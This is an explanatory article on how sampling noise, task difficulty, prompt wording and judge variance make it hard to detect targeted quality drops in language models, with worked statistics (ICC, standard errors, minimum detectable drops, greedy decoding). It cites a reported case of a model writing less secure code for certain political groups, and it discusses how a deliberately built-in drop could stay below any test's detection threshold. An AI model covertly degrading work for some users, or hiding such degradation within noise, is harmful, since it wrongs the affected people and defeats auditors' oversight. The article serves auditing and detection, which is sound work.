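# Sampling noise, task variation and the deniability of targeted quality drops in language models

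## What are the two kinds of variation, and how can a quality drop hide in them?

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to a written request, or prompt. The quality of its work varies for ordinary reasons. The same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, and some tasks are harder than others, whoever asks. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a model does worse work for some groups or organisations than for others. A drop in quality that depends on whom the work is for is called a *targeted drop*. The part of the prompt that says or implies whom the work is for is called the *group label*.

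Suppose two organisations use the same model to write code for their websites. The first organisation's code passes a security review 55% of the time and the second's passes 50% of the time. The second organisation's engineers wonder whether its name in the prompt contributes to the gap. The organisation may also have been unlucky, because the model produces its answers partly at random, or it may have asked for harder tasks. Either could produce a five-point gap without a targeted drop, so a real targeted drop of that size could be mistaken for either. The security firm CrowdStrike reported a real case of this kind in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, though only on average and not on every run.

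### Where the luck comes from

A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing one of them at random in those proportions. Each choice affects the ones after it, so one different token early in a program can lead to a different design further down, and sometimes to a missing security check.

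A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The model gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to produce the limiting case, *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt every time.

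Fixing the random seed also makes output repeatable. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random draws, so the same seed yields the same draws. The term *fixed decoding* covers both this method and lowering the temperature. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature changes the average score, whereas fixing the seed does not.

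### Splitting the variation in two

The *expected score* of a prompt is the average score the model would get over infinitely many runs. If code scores 1 when it passes the review and 0 when it fails, the expected score is the probability of passing. Nobody can observe the expected score directly, but *repeated sampling*, which means running the same prompt K times and averaging the scores, gives an estimate that improves as K grows.

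Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes every observed score as the sum of the prompt's expected score and a random part that averages zero. The expected score varies from task to task, and the random part varies from run to run. Statisticians measure such variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Since the random part averages zero on every task, the two variances add up without overlap, a result known as the law of total variance:

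total variance = between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance

*Between-prompt variance*, which Wang calls data noise, is how much expected scores vary from one task to another. *Within-prompt variance*, which Wang calls prediction noise, is how much scores vary between runs of the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The hard-task excuse depends on between-prompt variance, and the unlucky-run excuse depends on within-prompt variance.

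For a pass-or-fail score with success probability p, the variance between runs of one task is p(1 − p).

| Task | Success probability p | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.55)² | Variance between runs, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login form | 0.9 | 0.1225 | 0.09 |
| File upload | 0.7 | 0.0225 | 0.21 |
| Payment page | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.24 |
| Session management | 0.2 | 0.1225 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.0725 | 0.175 |

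The between-prompt variance is 0.0725, the within-prompt variance is 0.175, and the total is 0.2475. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, expresses the split as one number between 0 and 1:

ICC = between-prompt variance / total variance = 0.0725 / 0.2475 ≈ 0.29

So about 29% of the variation in this example comes from task difficulty and 71% from the luck of the run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats an ICC of 0.75 or more as a sign that task difficulty dominates, and one below 0.5 as a sign that the system is inconsistent or that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty. The paper shows what the ICC adds to a plain average by comparing two systems that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. A user of the second would far more often see the same task succeed on one run and fail on the next. The paper's measured ICCs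 ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the tasks.

Running each task once cannot show how much of the variation comes from luck and how much from task difficulty. With pass-or-fail scores, the total variance depends only on the overall pass rate, so here it is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 whatever the mix of tasks. If every task had an expected score of 0.55, all the variation would be luck and the ICC would be 0. If the model always passed 55% of the tasks and always failed the rest, all the variation would be difficulty and the ICC would be 1. These two models would look the same in a log with one answer per task. The same arithmetic explains why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, as this can simply move variance from the within-prompt part to the between-prompt part.

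Repeated sampling can separate the two kinds of variation, but the estimate needs a correction. The average of K runs of a task still contains some sampling noise, so the variance of these averages across tasks overstates the between-prompt variance by the within-prompt variance divided by K. With five runs of each task in the example, an uncorrected estimate would be near 0.1075 instead of 0.0725. Wang found the correction essential when K is small, and adding more tasks does not remove the error.

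The ICC also depends on how an analyst groups the runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare configurations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, so a high value there means the configurations really differ. Before pooling several tasks, the paper subtracts each task's average score so that differences in difficulty don't count as differences between configurations. A comparison between two organisations has to avoid the same confusion.

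### The smallest detectable drop

An observer sees a sample of runs on a sample of tasks, never the true average. The *standard error* measures how far the average of such a sample typically falls from the true one. For N independent tasks with K runs each, it is

standard error = √[(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / N]

With 100 tasks of the kinds in the table and one run of each, the standard error is about 5.0 percentage points. Five runs of each task reduce it to about 3.3 points. More runs cannot reduce it below 2.7 points, because reruns do not make the sample of tasks more representative. These figures also assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks often come in related batches, such as several requests about one piece of software. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated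 as if the questions were independent.

A difference between two averages also has a standard error. The difference is conventionally called *statistically significant* at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only 5% of comparisons where no true difference exists. This threshold limits false alarms, but a test can also miss a true difference. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size.

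*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) combines a test's significance level and power into a single figure for judging trials of social programmes. Applied to model quality, this figure is the *smallest detectable drop*, the true drop that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. The test detects a drop when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Estimates scatter around the true drop, so for 80% of them to exceed that threshold, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or about 2.8 standard errors in total. If the standard error of the difference is 2 points, the smallest detectable drop is about 5.6 points.

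Bloom preferred a one-sided test, which needs 2.49 standard errors. This test suits a checker who has named the disadvantaged group in advance. The stricter 2.8 is safer if the direction isn't fixed beforehand, because a checker who sees which group did worse and then tests only that direction doubles the rate of false alarms.

MDRC explains in *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* that a study can still detect effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but with lower probability. A true drop of half that minimum reaches significance about 29% of the time. Someone who wanted to hide a drop of that size would therefore probably succeed in any one test, but each further independent test would lower their chances.

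The smallest detectable drop can therefore be used to measure *statistical deniability*, the extent to which bad luck or hard tasks can still account for a difference. If a test's smallest detectable drop is ten points, both explanations will usually remain plausible for a five-point drop. A non-significant result from such a test is poor evidence that the two groups get work of equal quality.

Deniability in this sense depends on the test as much as on the drop. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of the Llama 3.1 8B model with a compressed copy whose accuracy was 0.79% lower. An analysis that treated the two accuracy figures as independent overestimated the noise, and the drop could not be distinguished from it. A second analysis of the same answers compared the versions question by question, using only the questions that one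 version got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't show which version is worse. If the versions were equally good, disagreements this lopsided would arise by chance fewer than twice in 100,000 times.

### Three observers

Who is checking determines which tests are possible. Suppose a targeted drop lowers one group's success probability by 0.05 on every task in the table.

A user with one answer can learn almost nothing from it about whether a targeted drop exists. When a user asks for a login form, the probability of insecure code is 15% with the drop and 10% without it, so an insecure answer is only 1.5 times as likely if the drop exists. Someone who had put the chance of a targeted drop at 1% should now put it at about 1.5%. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about online platforms: one odd recommendation "might occur for any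 number of reasons", and showing a pattern takes systematic statistical work.

An *organisation with logs of its own tasks* is better placed. Its logs hold many tasks, usually with one answer each and all under its own label. Over enough tasks, luck averages out, so the organisation can measure its pass rate quite precisely. But to tell whether that rate is low, it has to compare it with the rate of another group, which had different tasks. Wang compares this to two candidates who sat different years' exams, where the higher mark may only mean an easier exam. If just 7 in every 100 of the organisation's requests are for session management where the other group asks for login forms, its pass rate comes out 4.9 points lower with no targeted drop. Longer logs make the estimate of that gap more precise but don't reveal its cause.

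An auditor who can rerun any task under any label can test both excuses for a quality drop, an unlucky run and a harder task. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of luck. A *paired comparison* runs the same task under two group labels and analyses the difference task by task, which removes the difficulty that the two versions share. The design predates language models. Sandvig and colleagues describe audit studies in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, one typical of white applicants and one of Black applicants. The auditor of a model has an advantage over those researchers, because a model can repeat a task with no memory of earlier runs, while an employer may remember a résumé.

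### Whether and why

The auditor's reruns can only help show whether a difference exists. *Deniability of intent* concerns why it exists, particularly whether anyone intended it. CrowdStrike reported statistically significant differences between labels but wrote that it lacked the information to assess the reason for them. It thought an unintended side effect of political training was more plausible than deliberate training to write insecure code.

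Philosophers have studied this second kind of deniability in ordinary speech. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, asks how a speaker can make an intention obvious and still be able to deny it. Peet answers that the audience may be highly and justifiably confident about the intention without being in a position to know it. Similarly, evidence about a model's developer could be convincing but fall short of knowledge, even after the auditor has established the drop itself beyond doubt. A developer could also deliberately build in a drop too small for any available test to detect, in which case nobody would have grounds to ask whether it was intended.

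## How much of the variation lies within a prompt and how much between prompts?

Bad luck and hard tasks can excuse a quality drop only to the extent that scores vary between runs and between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by running every question 64 times for most of the models they tested. The questions came from two collections, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA tests AI agents on questions with short, checkable answers, at three levels. Level 1 questions need at most five steps and one tool, while Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and any tools. FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and the more capable GPT-5, both with web search. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

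| Questions | Model | Correct | ICC | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |
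| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.09 |

Averaging over many runs can remove only the within-prompt share of the variance, which is 1 − ICC. On GAIA Level 1 that share was 44% for GPT-4o and 23% for GPT-5, and on Level 3 it was 70% and 37%. At all three levels the share was smaller for GPT-5, the stronger model, so differences in task difficulty accounted for more of its variation.

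On FRAMES the order reverses, with 26% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5. GPT-5 got most of these questions right, so they differed less in difficulty for it, and its between-prompt variance was about half that of GPT-4o. The sample had just 50 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, they suggest that a stronger model does not necessarily make it harder to blame a bad answer on an unlucky run.

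The ICC also measures only the share of variance that lies between prompts, not the amount. GPT-4o failed so consistently on Level 3 that its scores hardly varied, which left little room for bad luck despite its low ICC. GPT-5 had about twice as much within-prompt variance on the same questions, although this made up a smaller share of its total. A checker who wants to know how many points of a drop could be bad luck needs the variances themselves.

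Unlimited reruns of each task would reduce the standard error of an average over a sample of tasks to √ICC times its one-run value. For GPT-5 on Level 1, the standard error would still be 88% of its one-run value, so reruns alone would barely weaken the excuse that the sampled tasks happened to be hard. Weakening it further requires a paired comparison on the same tasks, which is also subject to noise.

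Some of the within-prompt variance in these tests came from slow or failing software around the model rather than from token sampling. The agents searched the live web, and Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that crashed or took more than 120 seconds as a wrong answer.

### Newer models and other tasks

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two sets of instructions, and LeetCode's tests determined whether the code passed. Under the more detailed instructions, the ICC ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo across the 14 models with comparable settings, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited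 reruns would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have produced more variation between runs.

Several of the strongest models had some of the lowest ICCs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 87% of its runs and had an ICC of 0.66, while GPT-4.1 passed 60% and had an ICC of 0.78. Gemini's results still varied less within a prompt, with a variance of 0.039 against 0.055 for GPT-4.1. Its ICC was lower because few problems were hard for it, which reduced its between-prompt variance to 0.077, against 0.188 for GPT-4.1. When a model passes nearly all of its tasks, the total variance is smaller, but variation between runs of the same prompt can make up a larger share of it.

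*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found much lower ICCs. Variation between runs exceeded variation between scenarios on all nine measures. The ICC ranged from near zero to 0.31, and was 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion. A spoken conversation has many turns, and a small early difference can change the rest.

Scores on long technical tasks can also vary widely from run to run. *PLE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on physical-engineering tasks with seven harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Over three runs of the same task with the same harness, the best and worst scores differed by 15.4 points on average, and by 30 points or more in 105 of 595 cases. The average over the whole set of tasks varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.8 points between runs. A user could therefore attribute a large shortfall to chance if it appeared in a single result,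 but not if it appeared in the average over the whole set.

In general, the ICC is high when a model either can or cannot do each task, as with most of the LeetCode problems. It is low when interactions are long and random variation can change the result at many points, or when the tasks are all about equally hard.

### The wording of the task

Changing a group label changes the wording of a prompt, so a checker also needs to know how much scores vary when the same task is worded differently. Some studies call this variation "between prompts", which is easy to confuse with differences between tasks.

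Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts, all versions of this one instruction, and ran each 100 times per model. Because every prompt set the same task, the study could not measure differences in difficulty between tasks. The researchers counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

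| Source of variance | Quality (originality) | Quantity (number of ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same model and instruction | 11% | 34% |
| Version of the instruction | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of model and instruction | 12% | 11% |

Someone checking a single model can leave out the differences between models, and luck then accounts for about 18% of the remaining variance in quality and 69% in quantity. An unlucky run is therefore a more plausible excuse for a drop in quantity than for a drop in quality, even within the same set of answers. The instruction's share would probably have been smaller if all ten versions had been simple rewordings, but some added an example or told the model to play a highly creative person.

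In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts only in ways that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) they tested, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each wording only once, so if an answer changed from right to wrong by chance, their method attributed the change to the wording.

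The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six tests, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Swapping one organisation's name for another isn't much like either, so these figures can't predict how large an effect it would have. A checker can measure that effect directly with a *placebo label*, a group label that should make no difference.

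Estimates of the wording share can differ widely even on the same test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Romanou and colleagues put it at over half. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, put it at 2.7% and attributed about 80% to differences between questions. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. First, Messing used four clean wordings, under which accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, whereas many of the wordings in Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench were deliberately damaged. Second, Messing's percentages describe the variance of the average over 200 questions, not of single answers, and averaging removes most of the effect of a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

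Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Messing excluded this wording because many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variation to 70%. An auditor comparing group labels could similarly mistake a scoring failure for a drop in quality if one label led to longer or differently formatted answers that the scoring software could not read.

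Whether the effects of prompt wording cancel out over many tasks depends on the tasks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tested a small Qwen model with 16 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and collected 128 answers to each question under each one. On competition mathematics, chance variation between answers to the same prompt outweighed the differences between system prompts. Different questions also favoured different system prompts, so the effects increasingly cancelled out as the researchers added questions. On a test of following precise instructions, the choice of system prompt outweighed chance variation, and a good system prompt tended to help on most questions. If a group label in the system prompt shifted quality in the same direction on most tasks, its effect would survive averaging over many tasks. If it helped on some tasks and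 hurt on others, the average could look normal.

### The grader

Most of the evidence on runs and tasks comes from right-or-wrong scoring, largely because an answer key or a set of software tests can mark thousands of runs with little effort and nearly always gives the same answer the same mark. All the data behind Wang's findings come from tests of correctness. But much of the work people give models has no answer key. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a report can be accurate but badly organised. Right-or-wrong scoring would miss a targeted drop that affected only qualities like these, and its ICCs may not apply to them.

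Scores for such qualities often come from another language model acting as a judge, which adds a fourth source of variation. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same prompts repeatedly and then had all five grade every answer. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 general two-turn conversations, and MindEval, a set of 50 simulated therapy sessions. Their variance estimates give the following shares for a single score, with ranges covering the five models.

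| Source of variance | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 24–39% | 2–5% |
| Run | 0–9% | 1–12% |
| Strictness of the judge | 18–29% | 32–73% |
| Remainder | 35–50% | 18–51% |

The remainder contains disagreements between judges about particular answers and random noise in the judging. Tasks mattered little on MindEval because every session tested the same skills with a different simulated patient. On MT-Bench, the estimated variance between runs was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some judges gave both models close to full marks, which may have left little room for variation.

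Messing also found that differences between judges mattered more than random variation in a safety test where three judges decided whether 141 answers were acceptable. Differences in how often the judges accepted answers overall accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions accounted for 12%. Random variation between repeated verdicts was large for single answers, but it mostly averaged out and accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

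Even a single judge can give the same work different marks when grading it again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, measured this separately from variation in the agents' work. Over three complete runs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded one fixed set of runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.8. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the two kinds of noise appear to be similar in size. An analyst who grades every run once cannot separate them, and will mistake some of the judge's inconsistency for variation in the model's work.

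In a comparison between two group labels, a judge that is equally strict with both does no harm, because the strictness cancels out. The problem is a judge that treats the two sides differently. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to study a similar problem in comparisons between AI systems. Judges disagree about how much better one system is than another, and the error from this disagreement is

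variance of the judges' disagreement about systems / number of judges

The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so adding tasks cannot reduce this error. The same applies when the two systems are one model working under two group labels. If the judge can see the label and marks one group's work down because of it, a larger test will only measure the judge's bias more precisely. Hiding the label from the judge is a sensible precaution.

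Anand found that the disagreement became very small when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each answer separately. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The analyst can correct for this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

### Estimating the split from a few runs

Few checkers can afford 64 runs of every task. A handful is enough if the calculation includes the correction for the luck left in each task's average:

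1. For each task, calculate the average of its K scores and their variance, dividing the sum of squared deviations by K − 1.
2. Average these variances over all tasks. The result estimates the within-prompt variance.
3. Calculate the variance of the task averages and subtract the within-prompt variance divided by K. The result estimates the between-prompt variance.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing every task, so the tasks don't differ in difficulty, and a checker runs each task twice. The model will pass about a quarter of the tasks both times, fail a quarter both times and pass half once. The task averages will therefore be 1, 0 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.125. The within-prompt variance is 0.25, and the correction subtracts half of that because each average covers two runs. This leaves a between-prompt variance of zero, which is correct. Without the correction, the ICC would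 be 0.33, so a third of the variance would be attributed to task difficulty when all of it is luck, and the hard-task excuse would look stronger than it is.

This error affects the results of Mustahsan and colleagues, whose formula for between-prompt variance leaves out the correction. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, their estimated ICC was 0.648 after two runs, 0.614 after four and 0.561 after 64. The error is negligible with 64 runs. Adding the uncorrected sampling noise expected with two or four runs to the 64-run figures gives predicted ICCs of about 0.64 and 0.60, so the missing correction explains most of the decline.

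Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by treating 1,000 answers per problem from each of two models as the truth and estimating the variances of the difference between the models from only five answers per problem. Without the correction, the typical error was 70%, even with a resampled set of 2,000 problems. The correction matters most in paired comparisons like this one, where so little between-prompt variance remains that leftover sampling noise can easily exceed it.

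A corrected estimate from few runs is still rough. Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's ICC from two runs of half their problems and compared it with the ICC on the other half. The two differed by about 0.10 on average. Using all five runs reduced the gap only to 0.08, because much of it came from how the problems were split. Two or three runs per task are therefore enough for a first estimate, and adding tasks is then likely to improve it more than adding runs. If the tasks differ very little, the subtraction in step 3 can give a negative number, which analysts usually treat as zero.

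Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems. For conclusions about those 99 problems alone, the same margin was about twice as wide as necessary, because the difficulty of a fixed set of tasks adds no random variation. An organisation that only wants to know how a model handles its own fixed list of tasks can use a narrower margin.

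All of these calculations assume that repeated runs are separate. Anand sent repeated requests to the judges through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent. If a model's own answers were stored and returned this way, the ICC would be 1, and an auditor would wrongly rule out bad luck after what was in effect a single run. Anand discovered the problem by logging each response's identifier, which was the same for every copy.

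## Does decoding at temperature zero remove sampling noise?

Decoding at temperature zero removes the variation between runs of the same prompt by producing the same answer every time, much as the gateway in Anand's experiment returned stored copies of earlier judgments. A checker learns no more about the task from ten identical answers than from one, so rerunning the prompt won't show whether that answer happens to be worse than the model's usual work on it.

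Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling noise without changing the expected score. The login form in the earlier example passes its security review in 90% of runs, so the average of K runs has an expected value of 0.9, and its variance is the single-run variance divided by K. Greedy decoding instead gives the same result, 1 or 0, on every run, so rerunning it cannot recover the 0.9.

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), greedy decoding gives identical text only if the model's weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all stay the same. Commercial services do not always meet these conditions, and greedy decoding has a statistical drawback even when they do.

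### Freezing and averaging compared

Miller illustrates the case against lowering the temperature with a test of true-or-false questions, each of which the model answers with a single token. The model's expected scores on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the questions it nearly always gets right, gets right about half the time, and hardly ever gets right are equally common.

When the model samples its answers, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every expected score above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below 0.5 becomes 0. Half the prompts now score 1 and half score 0, so the between-prompt variance triples to 1/4. The within-prompt variance falls to zero, which leaves the total unchanged.

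Averaging K sampled runs of each question does reduce the total. In the same example, it multiplies the variance of the test result by

(1 + 2/K) / 3

The table applies this formula to a test of 100 questions.

| Method | Variance compared with one sampled run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled run | 1 | 5.0 points |
| Average of 2 runs | 2/3 | 4.1 points |
| Average of 4 runs | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
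| Average of 6 runs | 4/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited runs | 1/3 | 2.9 points |
| Greedy decoding, any number of runs | 1 | 5.0 points |

Four runs per prompt achieve three quarters of the possible reduction in variance. Miller's rule is to choose the number of runs per prompt, K, so that the within-prompt variance divided by K is small compared with the between-prompt variance, because further runs then make little difference.

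For other tests, averaging K runs multiplies the one-run variance by ICC + (1 − ICC)/K. Miller's example has an ICC of 1/3. At an ICC of 0.74, the median on the LeetCode problems, five runs reduce the variance only to 0.79 of the one-run value.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the expected scores are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three quarters of them are above 0.5, so greedy decoding raises the mean to 3/4. The between-prompt variance increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but the test now measures a pass rate that users would not get at the model's ordinary temperature.

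### Why the total stays the same

The four web-development tasks show the same exchange. The table assumes that greedy decoding gives the more probable result on each task.

| | Expected score when sampling | Greedy outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Login form | 0.9 | 1 |
| File upload | 0.7 | 1 |
| Payment page | 0.4 | 0 |
| Session management | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0.0725 | 0.25 |
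| Within-prompt variance | 0.175 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.2475 | 0.25 |

With 100 tasks of these kinds, greedy decoding gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Sampling each task once gives about the same error, while sampling each task five times reduces it to 3.3 points.

The reason is that the total variance of right-or-wrong scores depends only on the pass rate. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so if the mean score is p, the mean of the squared scores is also p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

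total variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If greedy decoding leaves the mean unchanged, it cannot reduce the total variance. It only causes sampling noise to be counted as task variation. This weakens the excuse of an unlucky run on paper, but strengthens the excuse of a hard task by the same amount.

If greedy decoding is perfectly repeatable, the ICC is 1 for any model whose scores vary across tasks. A high ICC can therefore mean that the model reliably succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, or simply that the analyst used a low temperature. ICCs from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable.

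The identity does not apply to graded scores, such as marks out of 100. Suppose a model writes two kinds of report, which average 60 and 80 marks. For each kind, a quarter of the runs score 10 marks below the average, half score exactly the average and a quarter score 10 marks above it. The between-prompt variance is 100 and the within-prompt variance is 50. If greedy decoding produced an average report of each kind, the scores would always be 60 and 80, and removing the sampling noise would cut the total variance from 150 to 100. Greedy decoding can't do this with right-or-wrong scores, because a single answer can't score an average such as 0.7. Even with graded scores, the greedy report isn't guaranteed to be an average one and could equally be one of the poor ones.

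### The frozen outcome may not be typical

Greedy decoding gives the most probable answer when the answer is a single token, but it may not for longer text, because it picks each token without regard to what follows. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding myopic for this reason and contrasts it with sampling, which draws each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

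Suppose that in the file upload task, the model can begin its program in four ways, with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The 30% opening always leads to insecure code, and the other three always lead to secure code. A sampled run passes the review 70% of the time, but greedy decoding takes the 30% opening and fails every time. The greedy outcomes for the four tasks would then be 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their variance would be 0.1875, about a quarter less than with sampling, but the measured pass rate would drop from 55% to 25%.

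Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found tasks that behave like this. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what people in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, the lowest being 0.075. For nearly all questions, the probability of success either started at 1 at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell. The values at zero follow from the reasoning that a model with no randomness either always solves a question or never does.

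Some of the questions whose success probability was 0 at temperature zero were easy, and their success probability reached a high peak at a temperature just above zero. A little randomness was usually enough to move the model away from its wrong greedy answer. An auditor who tested only at temperature zero would record these questions as certain failures. The four models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may be more or less common in the strongest current models.

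Whether a model answers correctly at temperature zero also depends on the exact wording of the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, took questions from six tests and had a language model rephrase each one without changing its meaning. They kept the versions that other models judged equivalent, and human annotators agreed with those judgments on about 97% of the pairs they checked. About 20 models then answered every version with greedy decoding. A typical model answered 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The figure was 37% for the multiple-choice exam MMLU and between 20% and 24% for two mathematics tests and a test of software tool use.

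For some questions, the model succeeded on the original wording but failed most of the equivalent versions, or the other way round. This affected 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions for the median model, and up to 23.6% for one model.

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but leaves the variation caused by a prompt's wording. Faghih and colleagues compared the two in a smaller experiment at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, two runs of Qwen-3 8B disagreed about 6.6% of the time on the same wording and 17.2% of the time on different wordings. Two runs of a prompt with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-prompt variance, p(1 − p), is half the disagreement rate, or 0.033 here. Averaging runs of a single wording would remove this variance but leave the effect of the wording.

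A checker who has to use greedy decoding can therefore write several versions of each task and average the results. This gives a graded score again, although the average is over wordings rather than runs. The versions must be the same for both groups, apart from the group label.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects more broadly to greedy testing, arguing that a deterministic score describes only one point on a much richer distribution and that other decoding methods often reveal abilities the greedy answer hides. For someone checking for a targeted drop, the setting the affected group uses matters most. If the group's software runs the model at temperature 1, the relevant drop is in expected scores at that temperature, and a greedy test could show a larger drop, a smaller one or none.

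Comparing results from different settings is riskier still. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, lists decoding among the settings that can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. It recommends testing both sides of any comparison identically. If one organisation's software requested temperature zero and another's used the default, their pass rates could differ for that reason alone.

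### Wang's test on CRUXEval

Wang measured both kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand and predict what programs do. Within-prompt noise was larger than between-prompt noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

The p(1 − p) identity alone does not guarantee this result, because Wang analysed differences between pairs of models on the same questions. The variance of such a difference depends on both the models' pass rates and how often their results differ. The finding therefore suggests that the exchange also occurs in comparisons, so a low temperature may not help an auditor who compares models.

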